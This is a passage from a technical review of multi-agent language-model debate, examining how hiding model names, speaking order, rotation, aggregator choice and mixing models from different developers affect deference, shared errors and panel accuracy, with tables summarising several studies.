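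In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) removed model names from a working system that rates political statements. Three agents with different roles score each statement from −2 to +2 on argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent sees the others' scores and reasoning and may revise its own. Dietrich ran 30 statements five times each and measured how far agents moved toward their peers' average score.

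In one comparison, the program hid model names only in the second round. That changed the movement by less than 0.02 points for every panel. In the other, it also hid the name of the model that had checked the facts beforehand. Each comparison had its own run with all names visible:

| Panel | Names visible, first comparison | Names visible, second comparison | Names hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
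| Three Claude agents | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Three Gemini agents | 0.407 | 0.469 | 0.432 |
| Three GPT agents | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| One of each | 0.354 | 0.391 | 0.422 |

Dietrich's data are too noisy to support the study's conclusion that visible names increase deference in panels of one model and reduce it in mixed panels. The two runs with visible names used identical settings, yet the Gemini panel's results differed by 0.062 between them, which is more than the supposed effect of hiding its names (0.037). The mixed panel's results also differed between these runs by more than the supposed effect. None of the effects was statistically significant, and the study can't measure accuracy because the statements have no right rating.

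The table does show that agents moved toward their peers by a similar amount whether or not they knew the models' names. This comparison is the closest thing to an independent test of anonymised debate among commercial models, and it gives little reason to expect a large benefit from hiding names alone.

### Recognising an author without a label

Anonymity also fails if agents can identify an author from the text. On a panel of different models, an agent might recognise its own answer by its style and favour it, or recognise the style of a model it regards as stronger and defer to that model. An agent can't use style to pick out its own answer if the panel consists of identical copies of one model.

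Early evidence on whether models can recognise their own text was mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three studies. One found that models had some ability to recognise their own text and tended to prefer it, another found no consistent ability, and a third found that some models did better than chance. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written a text, and most were right less than 90% of the time. If one text in ten was its own, a model could score about 90% by always answering "no". When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models gave answers close to random guesses.

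The strongest current models do far better at naming the developer whose model wrote a text. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. For texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%, GPT-6.1 Sol 59% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 29%.

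Anonymity worked better for the other eight developers, for which the best score was 35%. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Some errors were systematic. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. An agent could therefore favour or distrust a peer because it mistook that peer for another model.

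The detectors used clues such as punctuation, associating GPT with curly quotation marks, Claude with spaces around dashes, and Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. A few sentences about a multiple-choice question contain fewer such clues than a news article. Desai and colleagues also asked the models to identify the author, which debating agents are not asked to do. Their results show that models can identify authors, but not that agents do so in a debate or change their answers because of it.

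Recognition doesn't have to be deliberate, though. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that each of five chat models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own responses than when reading those of other models. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It appeared even when the text wasn't formatted as the model's own turn, but it was larger with that formatting.

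A model can be less uncertain about wording without preferring the answer, so this doesn't prove that large models favour their own contributions in a debate. It does point to a practical mistake, which is to keep an agent's earlier answer in the conversation as its own turn. That format reveals which answer is the agent's own, even with the labels removed. To hide this, the program has to start a new conversation each round and present all the answers together, as Choi and colleagues did.

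Putting every contribution into one fixed format, with the same punctuation and headings, would remove some of the remaining clues to who wrote it. Having another model rewrite the contributions would remove more, but it would also give that model control over what the panel reads. Even then, the content can reveal the author. When Desai and colleagues had AI paraphrase texts by people, this only partly hid who wrote them, because clues in what the writers said remained.

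## Does it help to rotate who speaks first and who writes the final answer?

Speaking first or writing the final answer gives an agent power in the panel, and hiding names does not change that. Rotation passes these jobs among the agents.

Speaking order and the choice of who writes the final answer both have measurable effects. But none of the studies cited here compares a panel that rotates either role with the same panel in a fixed arrangement, so the case for or against rotation has to rest on evidence about the roles themselves.

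### What speaking first is worth

In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran between one strong agent and two weak ones, the strong agent spoke either before both weak agents in every round or after both of them. The panels answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, and the results, averaged over ten pairings of models, were:

| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
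| Strong agent's influence | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Panel accuracy | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Alone, the strong models were right 62.32% of the time and the weak ones 41.29%.

Influence is again the strong agent's share of the disagreements that one side won. Disagreements are judged by what each model answered alone, because an agent that speaks late in a debate may never voice the answer it would have given. In one debate, the question was what determines the standard dimensions of machine keys, the small metal parts that lock a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the strong model gave the right answer, the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two weak agents had said "the thickness of the key", and it said the same. All three kept that answer to the end, so the transcript shows no disagreement.

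In all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. The panel was more accurate with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, less accurate in eight and equally accurate in two. The effect was largest on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where having the strong agent speak last instead of first cut its influence from 81% to 45% and the panel's accuracy from 54.0% to 49.3%.

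Little of this influence had to do with being right. A shift of 21 points on about 45% of the questions means roughly nine final answers in every hundred went to the strong side instead of the weak side, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 in every hundred. Most of the answers that changed with speaking order therefore brought no net gain, either because both sides were wrong or because gains and losses cancelled out.

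Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about speaking first. The strong model was always one of two Gemini models. And an agent that spoke last faced two messages against it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking first from majority pressure. The two weak agents were hardly a real majority, though, since both ran on the same model with randomness set to its minimum. Placing the strong agent between them would have helped separate the two effects.

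Order mattered more when the models were closer in ability. The influence the stronger agent gained from going first rose by 0.39 points for each point the accuracy gap narrowed. Extrapolating to two equally able models gives an advantage of about 29 points, although no pairing was that even. Speaking order may therefore matter most in panels of similar models.

### Making the late speaker harder to move

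Xu and colleagues also tried to offset the effect of speaking last by writing prompts that set an agent's *agreeableness*, one of the Big Five personality traits in psychology. They instructed low-agreeableness agents to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep their own answers unless they saw strong evidence against them. They instructed high-agreeableness agents to accommodate the others and move toward compromise.

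With the strong agent always speaking last, the results were:

| Prompts | Strong agent's influence | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

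Making the strong agent less agreeable restored a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last, and most of the lost accuracy. Also making the weak agents more agreeable gave the strong agent still more influence but lowered accuracy, presumably because they stopped defending answers that were sometimes right.

The personality prompt works only if the operator knows which agent is strongest, because giving it to the weak agents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. An operator who knows this can instead let the strongest agent speak first, which was slightly more accurate and needs no personality prompt.

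### When the first speaker has no advantage

In other settings, the effect of speaking first has faded, reversed or depended on the model. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent debate political questions in all six speaking orders. A separate model scored how much each statement agreed with a position on the topic.

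Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on three topics: abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents began further to the right when the Republican agent spoke first, and further to the left when the Democratic agent did. After ten rounds and a closing statement, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. The closing statement may account for some of this, because the researchers also found that announcing it shifted the agents' attitudes. In their main experiments, they had the neutral agent speak first, which is an alternative to rotation when one agent has no stake in the outcome.

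In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents, each with its own preferences, took turns proposing travel itineraries, and the others voted on each proposal. Each meeting ran three times, with the agents rotating through the three speaking positions. When their preferences conflicted, the others accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. When their preferences agreed, position made no clear difference.

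Kikuta's explanation is that later speakers could use what they learned from earlier proposals and votes. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it asked the others what they wanted. This kind of influence is useful, and a rule that stopped later agents from reacting would remove it. But an accepted plan isn't necessarily a good one. In another of Kikuta's meetings, an agent whose proposals kept failing gave in so the meeting could end, and a separate evaluation rated its satisfaction with the result 3 out of 10.

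The models also differ. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models debated in pairs, answering either simultaneously or in turns.

When the models answered simultaneously, GPT rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41% of their debates. GPT behaved very differently when the models took turns. With Claude speaking first, the pair agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's verdict before answering. With GPT speaking first, they did so only about 40% of the time, so Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading its verdict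 than without seeing it.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then estimated that each verdict already given in the same round multiplied the odds that the next speaker would repeat it by 8.7 for GPT, 5.2 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude. These disputes have no right answers, so the study measures deference rather than mistakes, and all three models are now old. It still shows that an agent that looks independent in one format can be the most deferential in another.

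### Rotating between questions

The simplest form of rotation changes the speaking order from one question to the next. Suppose the first of three speakers wins 60% of disagreements and the other two win 20% each. Over 300 disputed questions, a fixed order gives the agent that always goes first 180 wins and the others 60 each. With rotation, each agent gets 100. But on any single question, whoever speaks first still has a 60% chance of deciding the answer.

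Rotating these roles between questions stops one agent from dominating over the long run, but it doesn't make any single answer more independent. It also means that two users who ask the same question on different days may get different answers because a different agent spoke first.

Even in the long run, rotation balances influence only if the agents react to speaking order in the same way. Suppose A never yields and B always adopts the verdict of whoever spoke before it. When A opens, A's view wins. When B opens, A disagrees and B must decide whether to keep its view, so B can at best reach a stalemate. Alternating the order would leave A with more influence than B, much as it would have left Claude with more than GPT.

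The results of Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect on accuracy. Alternating between their two orders would average 69.3% influence for the strong agent and 67.6% accuracy. Always putting the strong agent first gave 68.8% accuracy, so rotation would cost 1.2 points. (A full rotation would also put the strong agent in the middle, a position they didn't test.)

An operator who doesn't know which agent is strongest can rotate the order or pick one of the two orders at random and keep it. Both approaches give 67.6% on average, but a fixed order may turn out to be the worse one, at 66.4%. Rotation avoids that risk. The operator can stop rotating after testing the agents separately on a few hundred questions with known answers.

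### Rotating within a question

A panel can also change the order from round to round, so that A opens the first round, B the second and C the third. This might reduce an agent's influence on each answer, not only balance it over many answers. However, B and C will both have read A's answer before either of them opens a round.

In the example about machine keys, the right answer was lost with the third message. Rotating the order in later rounds could not have recovered it, because no agent had stated it. Xu and colleagues also ran a pilot on 50 questions, in which agreement rose sharply in the early rounds and then levelled off. Rotating the order in later rounds would therefore affect the part of the debate where the least changes.

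Running the whole debate several times, with a different opening speaker each time, avoids this problem. If all the runs end on the same answer, the order probably didn't decide it. If they don't, the operator knows to check that question. Kikuta used repeated runs like these to measure the effect of position, and a panel could use them to detect when the order may have affected its answer. With three agents, this takes three times as much computation, so it makes sense mainly for important decisions or occasional audits.

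### Answering simultaneously

In a blind first round, all agents answer before seeing each other's answers, so there is no first speaker to rotate. This takes no more messages than a sequential round. It is therefore a better choice than rotation for questions with a definite answer, but Xu and colleagues didn't test simultaneous answers, so the size of the benefit for their panels is unknown.

Simultaneous debate can also have order effects, because the program has to list the other agents' answers in some order. According to Xu and colleagues, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* found that answers placed later in that list had more influence. Batra and colleagues found that position had almost no effect in their own prompts. Shuffling the list separately for each agent takes almost no effort, so an operator can do it before the disagreement is settled.

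Agents that revise at the same time can also swap positions and still disagree. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen's prompt put more weight on reaching consensus, GPT changed its verdict 5 times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini. Agreement rose much less, partly because in some pairs each agent adopted the verdict the other had just given up.

For tasks such as planning, where later speakers can build on earlier proposals, a panel can combine the two formats. Each agent first writes down what it wants without seeing the others' answers, and then the agents take turns making proposals. Rotating the speaking order is reasonable at that stage because the program has already stored an independent statement from every agent.

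### How an aggregator can tilt the result

An aggregator that reads the answers can follow the reasoning of a minority, which a vote can't do. But it can also be influenced by things that have little to do with whether an answer is right.

Even when the drafts are unnamed, repetition and style can influence the aggregator. If three agents make the same mistake, the aggregator reads it three times. Models also differ in how they format and phrase an argument, and an aggregator that wrote one of the drafts may find its own wording familiar.

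Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, tried to remove the first two influences. They used 220 competition mathematics problems and panels of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each of which solved every problem up to three times. At least one answer was right on 83.6% of the problems, but a majority vote chose a right answer on only 72.2%. Their method works like this:

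1. If all three models most often give the same answer, the program accepts it.
2. Otherwise, the program keeps one solution for each distinct answer, and a model rewrites these solutions in the same plain prose.
3. All three models read the rewritten solutions and choose one. If they agree, the program accepts their choice.
4. If they don't, each model judges again, this time seeing its chosen answer once and the strongest competing answer twice.
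5. An answer wins if at least one model has kept it under this pressure and a majority supports it in the second judgment. If no answer qualifies, the program uses the majority of the first judgments or, failing that, the most votes across both.

The second judgment uses the models' susceptibility to repetition as a test. In the experiments, the models changed 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their right ones under this pressure. They still changed 56.2% and 18.9% when the extra text added no new content and only copied a solution already shown. When they were just asked again, they changed 44.2% and 11.7%.

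| Panel | Majority vote | Bias control and injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 71.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 74.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 70.1% | 74.2% |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | 72.1% | 78.3% |

The comparison is fair to voting, which was allowed slightly more text in every case. The method found the right answer in 53.6% of the cases where the vote missed it, and kept 98.4% of the answers the vote got right.

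Having three judges instead of one doesn't explain the gain. Lee and colleagues also tested a method in which the same three models approved or rejected each answer on criteria such as sound reasoning, and the answer with the most approvals won. This method did worse than a plain vote with all four panels. Rewriting the solutions added about two points on the disputed problems, and judging again under pressure added four points on the problems where the judges still disagreed.

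The method still reveals which answer is most popular, because the program lists the most frequent answer first. One model also rewrites everything the judges read, which gives it a new influence over them, although final accuracy was similar when other models did the rewriting. All the evidence comes from mathematics, where a judge can check each step, and style might matter more in subjects where it can't.

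### How much the choice of aggregator matters

Lee and colleagues' judges picked from existing answers, but many systems have one agent write a new answer from everyone's drafts. In one design, Mixture-of-Agents, several models write drafts, an aggregator combines them, and the result goes to the next layer of models as a starting point. In *Attention-MoA*, Wen, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a step in which the models criticise one another's drafts. They then tried different aggregators with the same five models as contributors.

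With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as aggregator, the system won 91.15% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. Changing only the aggregator to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest in that role, lowered the win rate by 12.82 points to 78.33%. That was still higher than any of the five models achieved alone.

Wen and colleagues were surprised by Gemini's result because it does well on this benchmark by itself. Its raw win rate was the second highest of the five, but the 12.82 points come from a win rate corrected for answer length, on which Gemini alone ranked fourth and Claude ranked first. The best aggregator may simply have been the model whose writing the judge rated highest. Win rate also doesn't measure accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show whether any aggregator gave its own draft too much weight.

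If the best and worst aggregators took turns writing the final answer, the average score would be 84.7%, which is 6.4 points lower than if the best one always wrote it. Across all the answers, two models' preferences would be reflected instead of one, but each answer would still reflect only the preferences of the model that wrote it.

An aggregator can also undo the work of an agent whose job is to question the others. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) passed decisions about people along a chain of agents. Each agent divided 100% among three candidates who differed in age, gender and race, and a more unequal division gave a higher bias score. In a chain made up of a judge, an analyst, a critic and a summariser, the score fell at the critic for some models and then rose again at the summariser.

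The score also rose along chains of four identical agents, so the rise at the summariser may come from having one more agent read and extend the earlier reasoning, whatever its job. The score counts any firm preference as bias, even a justified one, and the prompts told agents to consider the candidates' demographic characteristics. The finding is therefore not good evidence that summarisers are biased, but it is a reason to check what an aggregator does with a critic's objections.

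### When to overturn a majority

An aggregator that can overrule the majority is most useful when the majority is wrong, but it risks replacing a correct answer when the majority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each case occurs. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

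Always siding with the dissenter would therefore correct about 25 answers out of 100 split votes and spoil up to 75. An aggregator that overturns only some majorities improves on the plain vote only if it is right more than half the time when it overturns one.

GPT-4o failed that test when it read the full debates and acted as judge. It corrected 70 answers and spoiled 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. But He and colleagues seem to count the majority as correct whenever the dissenter was wrong, although both can be wrong on a multiple-choice question. Overturning the vote when both are wrong doesn't lower accuracy, so the judge may have done less damage than reported.

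The paper's own method, Minority Sentinel, replaces the judge with a small statistical classifier. The classifier uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side and whether the dissenter raised new arguments, and it overturns a vote only when its confidence is high. It corrected 39 wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong, a gain of 1.71 points. The most informative features measured how much endorsement each side received. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by grading the arguments, but without them the gain was still 1.43 points.

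That gain is probably overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate confidence threshold for each benchmark after seeing which one worked best on the same questions, and they warn that this can overfit. The best single threshold gave a gain of only 1.08 points. The largest improvement, eight points, came on school mathematics, where the majority was right only 70.8% of the time. Choi and colleagues' much smaller models reached 94% on similar problems when required to answer in a fixed format. Some majority answers may therefore have been marked wrong because of their formatting.

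Training the classifier also requires a few hundred split votes with known answers. Even so, its sparing use of overrides is a good example for any aggregator. It kept most majority answers, including most of the wrong ones, yet improved results more than a judge that intervened over three times as often.

### Choosing who decides

An operator has four main options for settling a disagreement:

| Arrangement | Who settles a disputed question | Main weakness |
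|---|---|---|
| Fixed aggregator | The same agent every time | Its preferences affect every answer |
| Rotating aggregator | Whichever agent's turn it is | Quality varies from question to question |
| Several aggregators | A majority of the judges | Higher cost, and judges can share an error |
| Plain vote | Nobody beyond the original panel | It can't rescue a right minority |

A plain vote is the best starting point when the possible answers are easy to count. It gives no agent a special role, and GPT-4o's result shows that replacing the vote with a capable judge can make a panel perform worse. On disputed questions, several aggregators are worth the extra computation if they judge as Lee and colleagues' models did, with each answer shown once and in the same style.

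Rotating the aggregator is harder to justify. It uses no more resources than a fixed aggregator, and it prevents one model's preferences from shaping everything the panel produces, which may matter when the agents represent different organisations or the questions involve values. For factual questions, though, it means using a worse aggregator part of the time, and it still leaves each decision to one agent.

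Tasks such as reports and plans need someone to write the final text, and a fixed writer with limited powers may be better than a rotating one. The panel can first vote on the main conclusions, which the writer then has to state along with any dissent. To choose the writer, the operator can give each candidate the same stored drafts and compare the results. This takes little extra work because the panel produces the drafts only once. The comparison also directly measures the writer's power by showing how often the conclusion changes with the writer.

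## Does mixing models from different developers make a panel more independent?

A mixed panel uses models from different developers. Designers hope that its agents will share fewer errors before they talk, and that no single agent will dominate the discussion. The evidence supports the first claim, although the gain is smaller than one would expect from the number of developers. There is very little evidence on the second.

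### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared error by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer, using the stored answers behind two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
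|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair exceeded the chance figures, which assume that a mistaken model picks at random among the wrong options. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Compared with human ratings, the models tended to be too generous or too harsh on the same applications.

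Models from the same company shared more errors, but on Helm this mattered much less than accuracy. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company added about 2 percentage points, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6, both more than the roughly 5 points added by higher accuracy.

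Coming from different developers is little guarantee that a particular pair of models will make independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Mistakes in the answer key may partly explain why the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Accurate models miss fewer questions, and some of those they still miss may be marked wrongly. Two models that both give the true answer to such a question would count as sharing an error. But mistakes in the answer key can't easily explain why models share errors at every level of accuracy.

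Shared errors affect aggregators too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct. Choosing an aggregator from another developer reduces this problem only if it makes different mistakes from the models on the panel.

### What averaging can remove

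Suppose that k models each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. Each error then has a part that all the models share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the estimates leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the rest by k. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

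s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gives this formula and notes that it is a classical result. With r = 0.5 and k = 5, the result is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, so averaging five models leaves 60% of one model's squared error. If the errors were independent, only 20% would remain.

Averaging twenty models whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 still leaves 52.5% of a single model's error variance, and adding more such models never brings it below 50%. Five models with r = 0.3 leave 44%. Mixing looks attractive because replacing similar models with less similar ones can bring the variance below that 50% limit.

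The formula covers averaged estimates, such as forecasts or scores. For votes, the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to predict the result. In this invented example, two panels of three models answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong, first panel | Models that are wrong, second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
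| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, every model is right on two of the four questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so the correlation between their errors is zero. Yet a majority vote is right on one question with the first panel and on three with the second, so an operator who wants to know how accurate a panel's majority votes are has to check them against the correct answers.

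### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen also measured how often all the models fail together. This matters because a vote can only return an answer that some member gave. The same is true of a router, a program that sends each question to one model. Neither can therefore be right more often than

1 − share of questions that every member gets wrong

Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many small open models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so choosing among their answers could give at most 94.8% accuracy. The best single model was right on 83.6%. Because the 5.2% estimate is based on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

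The ceiling applies to methods that choose among the members' answers. Agents in a discussion, or an aggregator that writes its own answer, can arrive at an answer that none of the members gave at first. This could give discussion an advantage over voting, but only if the agents can work out together what each of them got wrong alone.

The question format greatly affects how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen compared results on 79 graduate-level science questions in two versions. In the multiple-choice version, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, every model failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%). If dozens of models choose from a list of options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Most studies of debate use multiple-choice questions, so they may understate how often a mixed panel fails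 together.

Lucky guesses could also explain a result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from 12 providers on 305 questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but if all 15 had guessed independently at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7%. The 98.4% figure therefore can't show that the group knows the answer and voting fails to bring it out, which is how the researchers interpret it.

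Their evidence on shared errors is stronger. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, the groups matched ability more closely than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But some of the failures reflect flaws in the test. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models hadn't received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

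### Three baselines, three verdicts

The 15 models in the law test averaged 74.6%. The vote therefore beat the average model by almost ten points and trailed the best one by six. It also beat 11 of the 15 models individually. Whether mixing "helped" depends on what the operator would have used instead:

- **The average member** is a fair baseline for someone who has no idea which model is best and would otherwise pick one at random. It is also the easiest to beat.
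- **The best member** is what an operator would use after testing the candidates. Choosing it on the same questions that measure the panel gives it a slight advantage.
- **A vote over the same models' first answers** shows what discussion adds. Without it, a mixed debate may get credit for a gain that came from having different models vote.

Chen computed the majority vote of all 455 possible three-model panels from a set of 15 current models. On average, these mixed panels scored 10 points below their best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one. Two weaker models can outvote a strong one, however different their errors are.

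Mixing helped when the models were of similar quality. Chen tested six models that each answered between 74% and 86.5% of the hard questions correctly, and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. With three answers per vote, the mixed votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. They were more accurate in all 60 splits of the data, by 1 to 5 points. On the mathematics problems, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

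Errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, while errors from different models had a correlation of 0.42. This is the most direct support for the claim that mixing models lowers shared error. By the formula, averaging estimates would leave 61% of the squared error with a mixed panel, compared with 87% with a single model. But mixing improved the vote by less than three points, which is a more realistic guide to what a mixed panel can gain on questions like these.

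### Do mixed panels deliberate better?

The best-known positive result on mixed debate comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*. Their method, Heter-MAD, changes only the choice of model in an existing debate design, randomly picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent writes a response. An agent can answer with one model in the first round and revise with the other.

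They tried this in four debate designs on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy was:

| Debate design | All GPT-4o-mini | All Llama 3.1 70B | Mixed | Mixed minus average of the two | Mixed minus the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
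| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing models consistently improves debate, based on percentage gains over the average of the uniform panels. When the mixed panel is compared with the better uniform panel instead, two of the four gains nearly disappear or become losses.

The two remaining gains look real. With Society of Minds, the standard debate procedure, the GPT panel was much better at competition mathematics and the Llama panel was much better on the MMLU knowledge test. On both, the mixed panel came close to the better of the two. Across all nine benchmarks, its accuracy was about a point higher than that achieved by picking the better uniform panel for each benchmark. The improvement came mainly from questions that only one of the uniform panels could solve, as one would expect if the models make different errors.

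However, GPT-4o-mini alone did as well at lower cost. When told to think step by step, it averaged 77.0% on the nine benchmarks. On the seven where voting is possible, a vote over its repeated answers scored 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the best mixed debate. The single model had a better prompt, since Society of Minds doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved the mixed debates too. Still, someone with access to both models could have used only the stronger one without losing accuracy.

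Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, were less favourable to mixed panels, mainly because they compared them with the best uniform one. They drew three agents from a pool of small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested the standard debate, a design in which an agent had to argue against another's answer, and a design in which each agent used a different method of reasoning.

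| Design | Questions | Worst uniform panel | Mixed panel | Best uniform panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | Text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Forced opposition | Text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Different reasoning methods | Text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Standard debate | Images and text | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Forced opposition | Images and text | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Different reasoning methods | Images and text | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

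The mixed panel won once, tied once and lost four times. The win is doubtful because a uniform panel of Qwen2.5-VL agents averages 49.5% on the same three benchmarks in the paper's main results, which would make that comparison a tie. Other averages for uniform panels also differ between the two sets of results, by up to 5.8 points, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

These figures conflict with Heter-MAD less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In every row, the mixed panel is closer to the best uniform panel than to the worst, so mixing protects an operator who would otherwise have to guess which model to use. With the standard debate on images and text, a wrong guess would have lowered the score by 33 points, while mixing lowered it by less than one. Mixing offers much less to an operator who has already tested the models.

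Neither comparison includes a vote over the mixed panel's own first answers, so neither can show that the discussion helped. *The Cost of Consensus* compared its small mixed teams with a control without peers, and discussion beat the control in only one of four cases. Voting probably explains part of Heter-MAD's gain too, since plain votes do well against debates among copies of one model.

### What discussion does to the variety

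Mixing models from different developers gives a panel more varied answers at first, but the agents can still converge afterwards, as Shu's judges from seven providers did.

On tasks without a single right answer, the loss of variety is a cost in itself. For *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had panels of five agents debate creative tasks such as proposing scientific ideas. They repeated each task from scratch many times and measured how different the final results were. Their score can be read as the number of distinct outputs among five, from 1 if all are the same to 5 if all are unrelated. For scientific ideas, they found:

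| Model on the panel | Quality, best of five separate drafts | Quality, debate | Distinct outputs, separate drafts | Distinct outputs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2 | 74.0 | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.5 | 77.2 | 2.79 | 2.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.3 | 82.5 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 64.1 | 3.13 | 2.72 |

Debate improved quality, as judged by a larger model, but reduced variety with models from all three families. The loss of variety was usually smaller on the other three tasks. Longer debates strengthened both effects. With Qwen3-8B, going from one round to five raised quality from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered the number of distinct outputs from 2.54 to 2.38.

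Each of these panels used copies of one model. The results therefore show that switching to another developer's model doesn't avoid the loss of variety, but they don't show how much a mixed panel would lose. One hint comes from a test in which agents with different professional roles started out more varied than identical agents, but their answers converged at about the same rate.

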